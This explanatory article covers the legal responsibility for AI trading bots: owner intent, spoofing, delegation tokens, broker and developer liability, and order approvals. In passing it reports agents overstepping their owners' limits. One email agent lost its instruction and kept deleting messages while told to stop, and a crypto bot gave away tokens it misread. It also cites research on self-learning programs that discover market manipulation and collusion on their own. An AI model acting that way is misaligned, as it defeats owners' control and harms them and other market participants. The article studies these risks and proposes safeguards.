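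Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on research into jobs where some results are easier to measure than others. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair may get unnecessary repairs, because it can count repairs more easily than it can check whether a car needed them. Investment returns are likewise visible every day, but a lack of safety may show only in a crash years later. It could therefore be better to give returns less weight when training a bot.

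### A bot that had its facts wrong

Finder presents Lobstar Wilde, the bot that gave its crypto holdings to a stranger in February, as an example of a system "misreading a plain-language instruction". The account of its owner, Nick Pash, contradicts this. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he says he gave the bot $50,000 and told it "to be himself and have fun". He doesn't mention telling it to tip anyone. The bot began sending money to people who begged online after it read a book about squandering wealth.

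The tips were in a token that a stranger had created in the bot's name. The stranger had also given the bot 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. Then a software error ended the bot's session, and the new session had no record of the gift. Pash told the bot to read its old conversations. The bot relearned its habit of tipping from them, but did not learn what its wallet held.

When someone asked for about $320, the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens and only then checked its balance. It treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them. Clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented this, because the bot was wrong about how many tokens it had just bought. Checking the balance before the purchase as well as afterwards would have prevented the mistake.

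In a post quoted by ForkLog, the bot wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars", perhaps for comic effect. Pash puts the loss at about $450,000 and the bot put it at $250,000, but SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens for only around $40,000. It isn't clear that the gift went against Pash's wishes, since he had let the bot use the money in any way and called those few days the most fun he had ever had with AI.

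A clear instruction can also disappear from a bot's memory. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes the AI researcher Summer Yue, who had told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's earlier conversation to make room, and dropped her instruction. The agent then kept clearing the inbox while she told it to stop. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the owner wrote and which instructions the bot still had when it traded.

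### When a bot discovers manipulation

Regulators may also need to know what an owner wanted, because some forms of market manipulation depend on the trader's purpose. In spoofing, a trader places orders that she plans to cancel, to create a false impression of demand. Suppose a bot holds 1,000 shares in a small company at $5. It places orders to buy 20,000 more at $4.99, other traders mistake this for real demand, and the price rises to $5.10. The bot sells its shares for $100 more than they were worth a minute earlier and cancels its orders. An honest trader might have placed the same orders and then cancelled them because bad news arrived.

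If the owner asked for what the bot did, investigators may find it fairly easy to prove. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, notes that trading programs leave a trail of orders and regulators can ask to see the code. A US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after hearing his programmer testify that Coscia wanted orders that would act as decoys.

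Yadav is more concerned about programs that pursue a legitimate aim in a disruptive way. In one burst, the broker Citadel Securities sent 65,000 orders for shares in a casino company in under a minute and cancelled them all. Citadel said it had sent such bursts by mistake, and regulators accepted this. Yadav thinks Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, is likely to be inadequate when the trader had no bad intent behind a particular action.

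An owner who tells her bot only to maximise profit gives it no reason to avoid spoofing. A bot that learns by trial and error might cancel a large order for some unrelated reason, sell at a better price and then do the same again. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) examines this possibility. In a summary of the article, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) write that self-learning programs could discover old and new kinds of market abuse, including tacit collusion, without being told to. They say legal concepts such as intent and causation "can arguably cease to function" when a program is autonomous and nobody can explain its decisions. But they acknowledge that people still played a large part in most trading systems at the time.

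Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, argues that a program can't legally form scienter, and that establishing the intent of the person behind it can be nearly impossible except in the most blatant cases. Dishonest traders therefore have a reason to hide behind programs. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, raises the more basic problem that liability requires a harmful act, and it isn't clear what it means for an algorithm to act. He looks for a solution in corporate law, where courts already treat companies, which also have no minds, as acting through their employees. This may help with a trading firm's bot, but it may not extend to a bot owned by a retail investor, who isn't a company.

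LLM bots differ from the programs in these arguments because they have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of spoofing and the laws against it. A bot may therefore refuse to spoof, or describe the plan in its stated reasoning, though the owner may never see that text. Small accounts also limit the damage, because brokers normally require cash for each purchase order. A bot with $1,700 couldn't place the $100,000 of false orders in the example.

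### Could an owner hide behind a vague mandate?

Suppose an owner writes, "Make as much as you can and don't bother me with the details," and her bot starts spoofing. If she didn't intend this, a case under Rule 10b-5 would have to rest on recklessness. Yadav describes the law as unclear on whether recklessness is enough, though many US appeals courts have accepted it. They generally ask whether the defendant knew of the danger of misleading other investors, or whether the danger was so obvious that she must have known.

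A beginner who has never heard of spoofing would probably not meet that test, but a former trader who chose the same words to avoid learning what the bot did might well meet it. Investigators would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as each owner's experience and messages to friends.

A warning would make the vague mandate a much weaker defence. Suppose the broker tells the owner that her bot cancelled 97% of its orders last week and that regulators may regard this as manipulation. If she leaves the bot running unchanged, she can't plausibly claim she didn't know. Brokers could quite cheaply provide evidence of what owners knew by monitoring cancelled orders and recording whom they warned.

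### Should harm matter more than intent?

Fletcher would drop the scienter requirement and focus on the harm an algorithm does to the market. Azzutti, in *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, proposes a similar change in the EU, with more power for its markets regulator and a role for bounty hunters. A vague mandate would then give the owner little protection, because nobody would have to prove what the owner wanted.

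Honest traders can also harm a market. The firm whose futures sales contributed to the 2010 flash crash really wanted to sell those contracts, and an owner whose bot sells on a false headline has deceived no one. A rule based only on harm could punish both. Negligence, which asks whether a trader took reasonable care, would be a milder standard. Yadav doubts that it would work well for very fast programs, because they rely on predictions that sometimes fail even when the programmer is careful.

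Courts have also struggled with open-market manipulation, in which someone makes real and otherwise legal trades to move a price. In November 2018, the CFTC lost such a case against the trading firm DRW. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Fletcher, 2019) reports that the court would not accept the regulator's theory of intent without further proof that DRW had made the price artificial or the market less efficient. Fletcher considers theories centred on intent inherently flawed, but *Gaming The System* (Leder, 2023) argues that courts should apply an intent-based approach to open-market manipulation claims under Rule 10b-5.

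The DRW case suggests that intent alone may not be enough to win, and that a harm test could also be difficult to apply. The CFTC lacked proof that the price was artificial, and under a harm test similar proof might become the main issue in every case. A sensible compromise would be to use harm to decide when to stop a bot, and intent to decide whether to punish its owner. A broker would then not have to establish what anyone wanted before blocking a bot that kept cancelling large orders.

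### Turning wishes into rules

An owner can prevent some disputes by making her mandate more precise before the bot trades. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider everyday language too ambiguous to enforce limits on its own. They propose that a model turn the user's limits into rules that ordinary software can enforce, much as some products already do with whole strategies, and that the user correct and approve them. For the chip-stock mandate, the result might look like this:

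| Owner's words | Drafted rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Dips" | Buy a share only after it falls 5% from its highest price of the past month | Whether there is a good reason for the fall |
| "Chip stocks" | Buy only from a list of 12 companies | What to do if one of them merges with another firm |
| "Keep my money safe" | Never buy more if shares would exceed $3,000, and don't borrow or trade options | How much the account may lose in total |

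The last gap is that the bot can keep buying as the shares fall. If $3,000 of chip shares fall by 20%, the owner loses $600, and the bot can spend another $600 to bring the holding back to $3,000. After five such falls, she has lost $3,000 without the bot breaking a rule. To prevent this, she needs a separate limit, such as a ban on further purchases once the account drops to $9,000.

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss errors when reviewing drafted rules, especially long ones, and that instructions can become outdated. An owner might spot a mistake more easily if the bot showed her the consequences. Before its first trade, it could ask whether she would accept a loss of $200, $1,000 or $2,000 if chip shares fell by 20%. Her answer would also record what she meant before anyone knew how the shares would perform.

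Too many questions would bring back the problem of careless approval, so South and colleagues suggest combining fixed rules for common situations with requests for approval in unusual or sensitive ones. The bot could buy a listed company's shares without asking, for example, but check with the owner if that company announced a merger.

### What a signed record proves

South and colleagues also propose a way to prove that a bot has its owner's permission. The owner logs in to an identity provider, a service that can confirm who she is to other websites, and registers her bot there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital record that links her identity to the bot's and can state what the bot may do and when the permission expires. A broker can check the token before giving the bot access to the account.

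Suppose her token lets the bot buy shares in 12 chip makers, up to $3,000 in total, until 31 December. The broker's software can reject an order for shares in any other company, even if the bot has lost its record of her instructions, as Yue's agent did. The token would also make it hard for her to claim later that she had set the limit at $1,000, unless someone had stolen her login. One drawback is that the identity provider could track which services her bot uses.

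A token proves that the owner gave the bot permission, but not why she gave it. It can include a summary of the bot's goal, but a trader planning to manipulate a chip maker's share price could sign for "long-term growth" just as a saver would. A signature also doesn't prove that the owner understood the limits. If she meant to risk 10% of her $10,000, she may have signed for $3,000 without working out that it was 30%. To establish her intent, investigators would still need her messages from before the trades, any warnings she received and a record of how she responded to them.

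## Who is legally responsible for a bot's trades

An owner who can prove what she told her bot to do still needs someone to pay for her losses if it did something else. Suppose she has $10,000 in her bot's account and tells it to buy $500 of a company's shares, which cost $18 each. The bot buys 500 shares instead of about 28, spending $9,000. If the price then falls by 20%, she loses $1,800 instead of $100, so the mistake costs her $1,700.

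She probably can't undo the purchase. US exchanges generally cancel a mistaken trade only if its price was far from the market price, and she paid the market price of $18. She could ask for compensation from her broker, from the company that developed the model or, if she has one, from her investment adviser. Her chances depend largely on who made the mistake.

### Whose mistake it was

| What went wrong | Evidence | Who would probably bear the loss in the US |
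|---|---|---|
| The model read "$500" as "500 shares" | The owner wrote "$500", and the bot ordered 500 shares | The owner, under the broker's terms |
| The broker's software turned a $500 order into 500 shares | The bot's order was correct | The broker |
| The broker's software ignored the owner's $1,000 limit per trade | The broker had saved the limit | The broker |
| The owner typed "buy 500" | Her own message | The owner |

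Responsibility is hardest to assign for the model's mistake, because the broker received a valid order from a bot the owner had authorised. Robinhood gives outside bots one tool that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. The bot could have used the first tool to check the purchase, but nothing in Robinhood's description suggests it had to.

The amount she can recover also depends on what she did next. Courts and arbitrators generally don't compensate claimants for losses they could reasonably have avoided. Suppose she saw the notification when the price was $17.50, but kept all 500 shares because she hoped they would rise. If she had sold the 472 shares she didn't want at that point, the mistake would have cost her about $236. The broker could argue that the other $1,464 of her loss came from her decision to wait. It might even argue that she had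 accepted the whole purchase by keeping the shares, which lawyers call ratification.

### What customers agree to

Finder's comparison of brokers' disclosures includes these terms:

| Service | Who bears the risk of a bad trade | What might have stopped the $9,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the bot's trades | A limit on trade size, or approval of each order |
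| Public | The customer is solely responsible for judging a strategy and checking the instructions | Checking the bot's instructions before it goes live |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Reading the fixed rules and testing them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for trading | A cap on trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | The same, although Coinbase has registered this service as an adviser | Approval of each action |
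| Webull | The customer must verify orders, and Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed decisions | The customer's own checks |

Webull's customers may also have more money at risk, because an outside bot connects to their main account and Finder found no mention of a separate one.

A broker's terms can't remove all of its duties. The US Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules, so a customer who has accepted "all risk" keeps any protections they give her. A broker also can't decide by contract who has broken the law. To convict a customer over her bot's trades, a prosecutor would have to prove every element of the crime, including her intent where the law requires it. This is true even if Robinhood's wording suggests, as lawyers from Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog think it does, that the customer is responsible even for crimes her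 bot commits.

A dispute with Robinhood would normally go to arbitration, which customers agree to in advance in its *Brokerage Application Agreement*. Arbitration suits a $1,700 claim fairly well, because a single arbitrator can decide small cases from documents, without a hearing. But arbitrators usually don't have to explain their awards, and an award doesn't bind later arbitrators. Even if several owners won, it might remain unclear what brokers owe everyone else.

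### Outside bots and Robinhood's own

Robinhood's terms fit an outside bot reasonably well because the customer chooses the model, often pays another company for it, and writes the instructions. Robinhood provides the account and carries out the orders.

Robinhood's disclaimers fit its own in-app bots much less well than third-party ones. At the end of October, its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertised both kinds above a single set of disclosures. These referred only to "third-party AI agents", which Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit". Finder takes this to cover the in-app bots too, but Robinhood chooses which models its customers can use in those bots and supplies the tools and data.

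Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested the company's own bot before its release, calls the bot "a first-party experience powered by a third-party large language model". Robinhood supplied the tools, skills and interface, and Anthropic ran the model. Robinhood still denied that the output was its own, and excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allows. A dissatisfied tester's only remedy was to stop using the bot, unless the ordinary customer agreement provided another. The terms customers sign may differ, but these suggest that Robinhood wants to avoid responsibility for the model even when it supplies the rest of the product.

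A court or arbitrator might not accept that division. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind US courts, but the same reasoning could apply to a broker that offers a bot in its own app.

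In 2021, FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million over several failings. One was letting "option account approval bots" decide, with little human oversight, which customers could trade options. These bots approved accounts rather than placing trades, so the case is only a partial guide to who is responsible for a bot's trades. But it shows that a broker must supervise its own systems even if it calls its accounts self-directed.

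### What FINRA's 2026 report adds

FINRA's 2026 oversight report could help an owner argue that the broker should have expected this mistake. The report lists agents going beyond what their users intended as a risk, and an order 18 times larger than the owner wanted is an obvious example. FINRA's warnings about missing human approval and reasoning that is hard to audit may also apply. According to The Decoder, FINRA also recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where agents need human oversight.

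The report is guidance, however, and gives her no right to compensation. FINRA expects firms to supervise AI as they would any other technology, but Finder points out that FINRA didn't write its rules with customers' outside bots in mind. Brokers told FINRA that they mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so some of the report's warnings may mainly concern firms' internal systems. The report therefore probably helps her more against a broker that supplied the bot than against one that only connected it.

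### When a bot's suggestion counts as a recommendation

Much of the legal debate about bots concerns advice. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy. The SEC has not defined "recommendation" precisely and considers all the circumstances, including whether a customer could reasonably take a message as a call to action and whether the message would influence her to trade. The more closely the message fits her situation, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

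This rule wouldn't help the owner much, because she chose the shares and the amount herself. She needs a claim that someone failed to carry out her instruction, which the rules on advice don't directly provide.

Suppose instead that she had asked Robinhood's own bot to find a promising company for her $500, and it had read her portfolio before suggesting this one. That looks very much like a recommendation. Robinhood's *RHF Use and Risk Disclosures* makes customers solely responsible for their orders unless the firm "clearly identifies a communication as an individualized recommendation". But the legal test for a recommendation depends on what the customer could reasonably understand, so Robinhood can't avoid that test just by leaving off the label.

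She would still have to show that the recommendation came from Robinhood, which compares a bot's suggestions to advice from a friend or the internet. Even if she succeeded, a bad choice of company would account for only $100 of her loss, with the other $1,700 coming from buying the wrong number of shares.

### When a bot is an investment adviser

Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interest before their own. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is broadly anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. The Act exempts brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their work as brokers and who receive no special payment for it.

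In 2019, the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside this exemption. A person at a brokerage who decided alone and on an ongoing basis what to buy and sell for a customer would therefore need to work for a registered adviser. Robinhood's own bot is most like that person when the account owner tells it to choose the investments itself and turns off approvals. It is much less like that person when the owner tells it to buy $500 of a named share.

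How Robinhood charges for the service could also matter. Roberts reports that customers will generally pay the standard rate for the text the models process. A customer could argue that this fee is a special payment for advice. Robinhood could reply that it is passing on the cost of computing, and that the customer makes the decisions through her instructions.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell consider it unsettled whether an autonomous bot gives investment advice. If it does, the adviser could be the model's developer, the platform that runs the bot or a company that licenses it to customers. The lawyers think the SEC may decide these questions case by case, through enforcement actions that firms could contest in court for years. They compare this with the long dispute over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are liable for what others do with it.

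The owner would have a much better claim if a registered adviser had run the bot and made the same mistake. Advisers commonly reimburse clients for trading errors the adviser made. The SEC wrote in 2019 that there are few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could properly ask a retail client to sign away her right to sue over its conduct. But if the adviser refused to pay, the Advisers Act would allow the owner only to cancel the contract and recover fees. She would have to rely on the contract or on state law to recover the $1,700.

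Robinhood also owns a registered adviser, which runs its Robinhood Strategies service. The same app may therefore offer a customer two automated ways to invest, and she could easily assume that both come with a fiduciary duty when only one does.

### Claiming from the model's developer

The AI company is best placed to stop its model from confusing dollars with shares, but an investor may find it especially hard to recover money from that company. If she connected an outside bot, she probably has a contract with the company through her subscription, and AI companies' consumer terms often limit damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous six to twelve months, or $100 if that is more. If she pays $20 a month and the terms count a full year, she could recover at most $240.

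An investor who uses a broker's own bot may have no contract with the developer. In Robinhood's employee test, for example, Anthropic handled testers' data under an agreement with Robinhood. The investor could still sue the developer for negligence, but US courts often deny compensation for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. She would face fewer legal obstacles if the bot had damaged physical property, such as her car.

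### What SIPC covers

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) wouldn't pay for this loss. SIPC is a nonprofit that protects customers whose cash or securities are missing when their broker fails, up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. According to Finder, it doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice.

If her broker went bankrupt the next day, SIPC would try to restore the 500 shares in her account, now worth $7,200, but would not return the $9,000 she paid for them. SIPC also doesn't protect cryptocurrency held through Robinhood. Under Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement*, customers agree that giving someone else access to their crypto account is "solely at my risk."

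### The European Union

EU law also distinguishes between carrying out an order and giving advice. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that gives a client personal investment recommendations, or manages her portfolio at its own discretion, must check that the investments suit her. It has to ask about her finances, her knowledge and how much she could afford to lose. A broker that only carries out a client's order for ordinary listed shares can usually skip these checks if it warns her that it is doing so.

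A broker that receives orders from a client's outside bot would probably be in that last position, while one that supplied a bot and let it choose investments would probably be managing the client's portfolio. Under an EU regulation that supplements MiFID II, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for checking suitability. This is more settled than in the United States, where brokers and their customers can still dispute whether a bot gives advice.

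The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took the same view of AI in a May 2024 statement. It expects a firm's management to take responsibility for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, including when staff use other companies' chatbots, with or without their managers' approval. The statement addresses investment firms' own use of AI, so it supports a claim against a firm that supplies a bot but doesn't settle who is responsible when the client brings one.

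An owner can't use the AI Act to claim her $1,700. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people can repay loans and pricing life and health insurance, but not choosing investments. Companies must still tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The EU's new rules on defective products will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not trading losses.

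None of this would necessarily help if the bot bought the wrong number of shares. It could choose a suitable company and still buy 18 times too many of its shares, so the owner would also have to rely on the firm's duty to carry out her instructions properly.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept much the same distinction since leaving the EU. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5657408*, a customer, Mr M, complained that Robinhood's explanation of stop orders, such as stop-losses, was misleading. An investigator noted that Robinhood offered an execution-only or self-directed service, so its customers were responsible for their own decisions and orders. She thought it reasonable to expect Mr M to follow links to more detailed information. Mr M disagreed, and an investigator's opinion is not an ombudsman's final decision. Still, an owner who complained about an outside bot could expect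 a similar argument.

The bot's owner might have a stronger case under the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help retail customers pursue their financial goals. It can apply even when a firm gives no advice. Confusing $500 with 500 shares is a foreseeable mistake, so she could ask whether the broker had tested for it and why its software hadn't flagged an order for $9,000.

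The duty doesn't guarantee a refund, because the FCA still expects customers to take responsibility for choices they understand. Customers also can't sue a firm for breaching the duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them and can order the firm to pay compensation. For a claim of this size, that may be more useful than a right to sue.

### What approving an order changes

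Suppose the owner must approve each order. Her phone shows "Buy 500 shares, estimated cost $9,000", and she taps the approve button without reading the message. She would struggle to claim that the purchase was unauthorised, because she approved that exact order. If the screen had shown only the company's name, she could argue that she had no chance to notice the mistake.

A customer's approval of a trade doesn't remove a broker's duties if the broker recommended it. Customers of human brokers usually approve recommendations too, and Regulation Best Interest exists to protect them when they do. Approval can strengthen the case that the broker's bot made a recommendation, since the bot suggested a trade and asked the customer to agree. With approvals turned off, there may be no suggestion for the customer to consider, but the bot has more discretion and so looks more like an adviser. A broker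 therefore can't escape both the rules for brokers and the rules for advisers by turning approvals on or off.

Robinhood's agreement with testers made them responsible for every trade placed while approvals were off. Testers also accepted that they might not see prices or disclosures normally shown before a trade. Turning approvals back on would not cancel an order the bot had already sent. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for customers with outside bots, so those customers may not have this choice yet.

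An owner who approves her bot's orders out of habit is unlikely to stop a bad one. Suppose the bot proposes 20 orders a day and one in 1,000 has the wrong amount. She will see a bad order about once every 50 trading days, after approving hundreds of good ones. If she notices and stops one bad order in five, her approval of the other four makes it harder to claim compensation for them.

Research on doctors suggests that this kind of inattention is common even when the stakes are high. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computer warnings about the drugs they prescribed. Many warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable. An owner whose bot is nearly always right has much the same reason to stop paying attention.

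A broker could test how carefully its customers read the orders they approve, much as airport scanners sometimes display a fake image of a weapon to check that screeners are paying attention. It could occasionally show a bot's owner a dummy order that it would never place, such as one for 500 shares when she had asked for $500 worth. If she approved it, the broker would know that her approvals offered little protection, and could ask her to approve only unusually large orders.
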